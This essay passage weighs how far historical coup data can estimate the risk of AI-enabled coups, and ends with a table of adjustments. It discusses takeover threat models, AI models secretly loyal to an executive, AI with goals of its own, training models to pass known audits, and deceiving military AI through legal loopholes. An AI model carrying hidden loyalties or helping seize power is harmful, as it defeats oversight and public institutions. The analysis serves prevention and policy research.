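Some coups replace a whole regime, while others replace only its leader. The Wikipedia article *Coup d'état* summarises a study in which about half of all coups installed a new autocracy. The share that only changed the existing regime's leadership fell from a third during the Cold War to 10 percent afterwards, while the share that led to democracy rose from 12 to 40 percent. Albrecht and colleagues find that coups by political insiders tend to preserve autocracies, while coups by other officers can end them. Some regimes that began with a coup, such as the Assads' in Syria, have lasted for decades.

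How leaders take power also affects their risk of being forcibly removed. Sudduth's *The Rise Predicts the Fall* found that, among leaders who were not democratically elected, those who overthrew an entire regime with a strong and loyal coalition were less likely to be removed this way, because they had shown potential rivals how strong they were. A company that defeated a government with robots would also have shown potential rivals its strength.

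AI could keep a ruler in power longer by replacing the people he depends on. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana eventually had to hand over power because so many parts of society opposed it. If machines could keep the economy and the administration running, such opposition would matter much less. A ruler with a 10 percent chance of losing power each year has a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty years (0.9²⁰). If AI cut the yearly risk to 1 percent, his chance would be 82 percent. Old age would still limit his rule, but Forethought argues that AI systems could keep pursuing his goals far into the future.

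Obedient AI would not be enough for permanent rule, because other countries could prevent it if the coup leaders controlled only one state, as Forethought concedes. The AI might also have goals of its own and remove the ruler. Researchers can use data on how long leaders last to correct the base rate for ordinary dictators ruling for ten or twenty years, but they can't derive a rate for permanent rule from these data because there are no past cases.

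### A single transition in an unusual place

A yearly rate works best for events that could happen in any year. The development of AI that can replace soldiers and officials may happen only once, and most of the coup risk may fall within a short period. Suppose the risk is 2 percent a year for three of the next 30 years and practically zero in the other 27. The total risk is then about 6 percent (1 − 0.98³), or an average of 0.2 percent a year. That average is a tenth of the risk in the three dangerous years and too high for the rest.

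The worked estimate for the United States partly addressed this problem by using one rate before the AI arrives and another afterwards. But it kept the higher rate for the remaining 25 years, which is too long if a country soon builds safeguards that work. The transition could also be slower than Forethought fears, because armies usually take years to buy and test new equipment, however fast research moves.

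Most past coups also happened in countries very unlike those that lead in AI. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, which predates the recent coups in the Sahel, counts about 29 coups and attempts since 2010. Of these, 22 were in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' human development ranking. The worldwide rate therefore overstates the ordinary risk in the United States. The rate for old, rich democracies is a better estimate of that risk, but it may be too low for an AI-enabled coup, which is most likely in the countries with the strongest AI.

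Statistical models of coup risk have the same problem. In a student project described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, the military's influence in government was more than six times as important as any other predictor. A model like this would rate the United States as safe even if an AI company gained enormous influence over the government, unless somebody added a variable for it. The United States' long record of stability is still relevant, because it reflects courts, elections and a free press as well as obedient soldiers, and those institutions would not disappear as soon as the army began using robots.

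Correcting for wealth could also mislead, because the usual models would predict a lower risk of a coup if AI made a country much richer. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and often become less accountable to them, and the same might happen to a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies. AI could also cause mass unemployment and political conflict, which would raise the risk of ordinary coups. Coup data can help estimate that risk, since they already show an association between coup attempts and both recessions and protests.

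Finally, coup data count a coup in Gabon the same as one in the United States. Forethought warns that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could let its leaders dominate the rest of the world. Even a small probability of such a coup could therefore deserve a lot of attention, though this doesn't make the base rate too low or too high.

### What could make an AI-enabled coup harder

AI could also help people prevent coups, and coup data include no cases of this. An estimate that counts AI's help to plotters but not to defenders will be too high.

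Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotters. His own answer, which Davidson accepted, was that the defenders would have weaker AI if the plotters had exclusive access to the best systems. Sharing those systems with the legislature, the courts and independent auditors would therefore remove much of the plotters' advantage. Sharing would help less against robots that openly obey the president, because the legislature could use its own AI to analyse his plans but couldn't install it on machines the army controls.

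Competition between developers makes exclusive access less likely, and Cotra found the leading companies only months apart in 2026. Forethought notes that more than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds every year. Employees who move between companies take knowledge with them, which makes a large lead harder to keep. Forethought still expects the number of leading developers to shrink, because the cost of building the best model keeps rising.

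Davidson suggests that AIs from two independent developers could examine each other for secret loyalties. One company's AI might also control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If each AI had an independent 10 percent chance of being secretly loyal to its own company's chief executive, there would be only a 1 percent chance that both were compromised, and even then they would serve different people. But someone who controlled only the shutdown system could stop the army from defending the government, which might be enough for plotters with a small force of their own.

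Audits would also make a secret loyalty risky for the person who ordered it. Records of the training data might survive, employees might run tests of their own, and outside users might notice something strange. Davidson therefore thinks a chief executive might remain unsure until quite late whether he could get away with it. The main difficulty for auditors is access, since they may have weaker AI than the company or no permission to see its training data. Company staff who know a test in advance could also train a model to pass it, which is a reason to keep the details of tests from the teams that train models.

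A chief executive might also fear his own AI. Filan argued that an AI able to hide its loyalty to its owner could also be hiding goals of its own, and that even a 1 in 20 chance of this should worry someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the system has already accepted that risk, and that training the system to be loyal to one person need not increase the risk much. But he agreed that plotters would have to spread their AI faster and further than they otherwise would, so anyone who took the danger seriously would have a reason to hold back.

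AI systems might refuse to help. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and reject requests to insert secret loyalties. Copies of the same model would probably all refuse the same order, while human soldiers might divide. But the copies could also all accept the same bad argument. AI systems often know less about a situation than the people giving the orders, so they are easier to deceive. A commander with a stronger private AI could use it to search for a legal loophole that the military systems would accept.

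Perfect obedience to the law also has drawbacks. Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal under British law. Albrecht and colleagues found that some coups bring down autocracies, so robots that always defended the legal government would protect dictators too. Davidson suggested that in a constitutional crisis, AI systems could follow the ruling they would expect from the Supreme Court if its judges were being reasonable. This would leave the systems some flexibility, but people would have to trust them to judge what is reasonable.

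A company's leaders would also need to control hundreds of specialised military systems, a technical obstacle that Davidson described. The armed forces already look for foreign spies and sabotage, and the same precautions might expose the plot. Plotters also couldn't rehearse the coup, and many would never try if they were unsure that the machines would obey.

This obstacle would shrink if AI from a single company designed most of the equipment, because the designs might then share weaknesses. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It believes these measures could make the risk very low, but admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them while trying to seize power. The measures would probably work better against company leaders and ambitious officers than against a president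 who controls what the army buys.

### Which gaps an adjustment can fill

The table gives the direction of each error on the assumption that the missing feature turns out to be important.

| Feature | Error in the base rate | Can adjusting coup data repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plotter already holds office | Too low in the Powell–Thyne data | Yes, by adding self-coups from other lists |
| The plotters lead a company | Too low | Barely, since dissident coups are only a loose match |
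| Preparation stays hidden for years | Too low for attempts, less so for successes | No |
| The takeover breaks no law | Too low | No, though data on democratic decline may help |
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Too low | Only with an assumed multiplier |
| The new ruler stays for decades | Too high for lasting rule, unless AI lengthens it | Partly, with data on how long leaders last |
| The ruler stays permanently | Unknown | No, because there are no past cases |
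| Danger is concentrated in a few years | Too low in those years, too high in others | Partly, with a separate rate for each period |
| The leading AI states rarely have coups | Worldwide rate too high for ordinary coups, narrow rate perhaps too low for AI-enabled ones | Partly, with a narrower class and an assumed multiplier |
| Defenders, auditors and rival companies use AI too | Too high once the estimate includes AI's help to plotters | Only with an assumed reduction |
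| AI systems refuse, or prove too hard to control | Too high once the estimate includes AI's help to plotters | Only with an assumed reduction |
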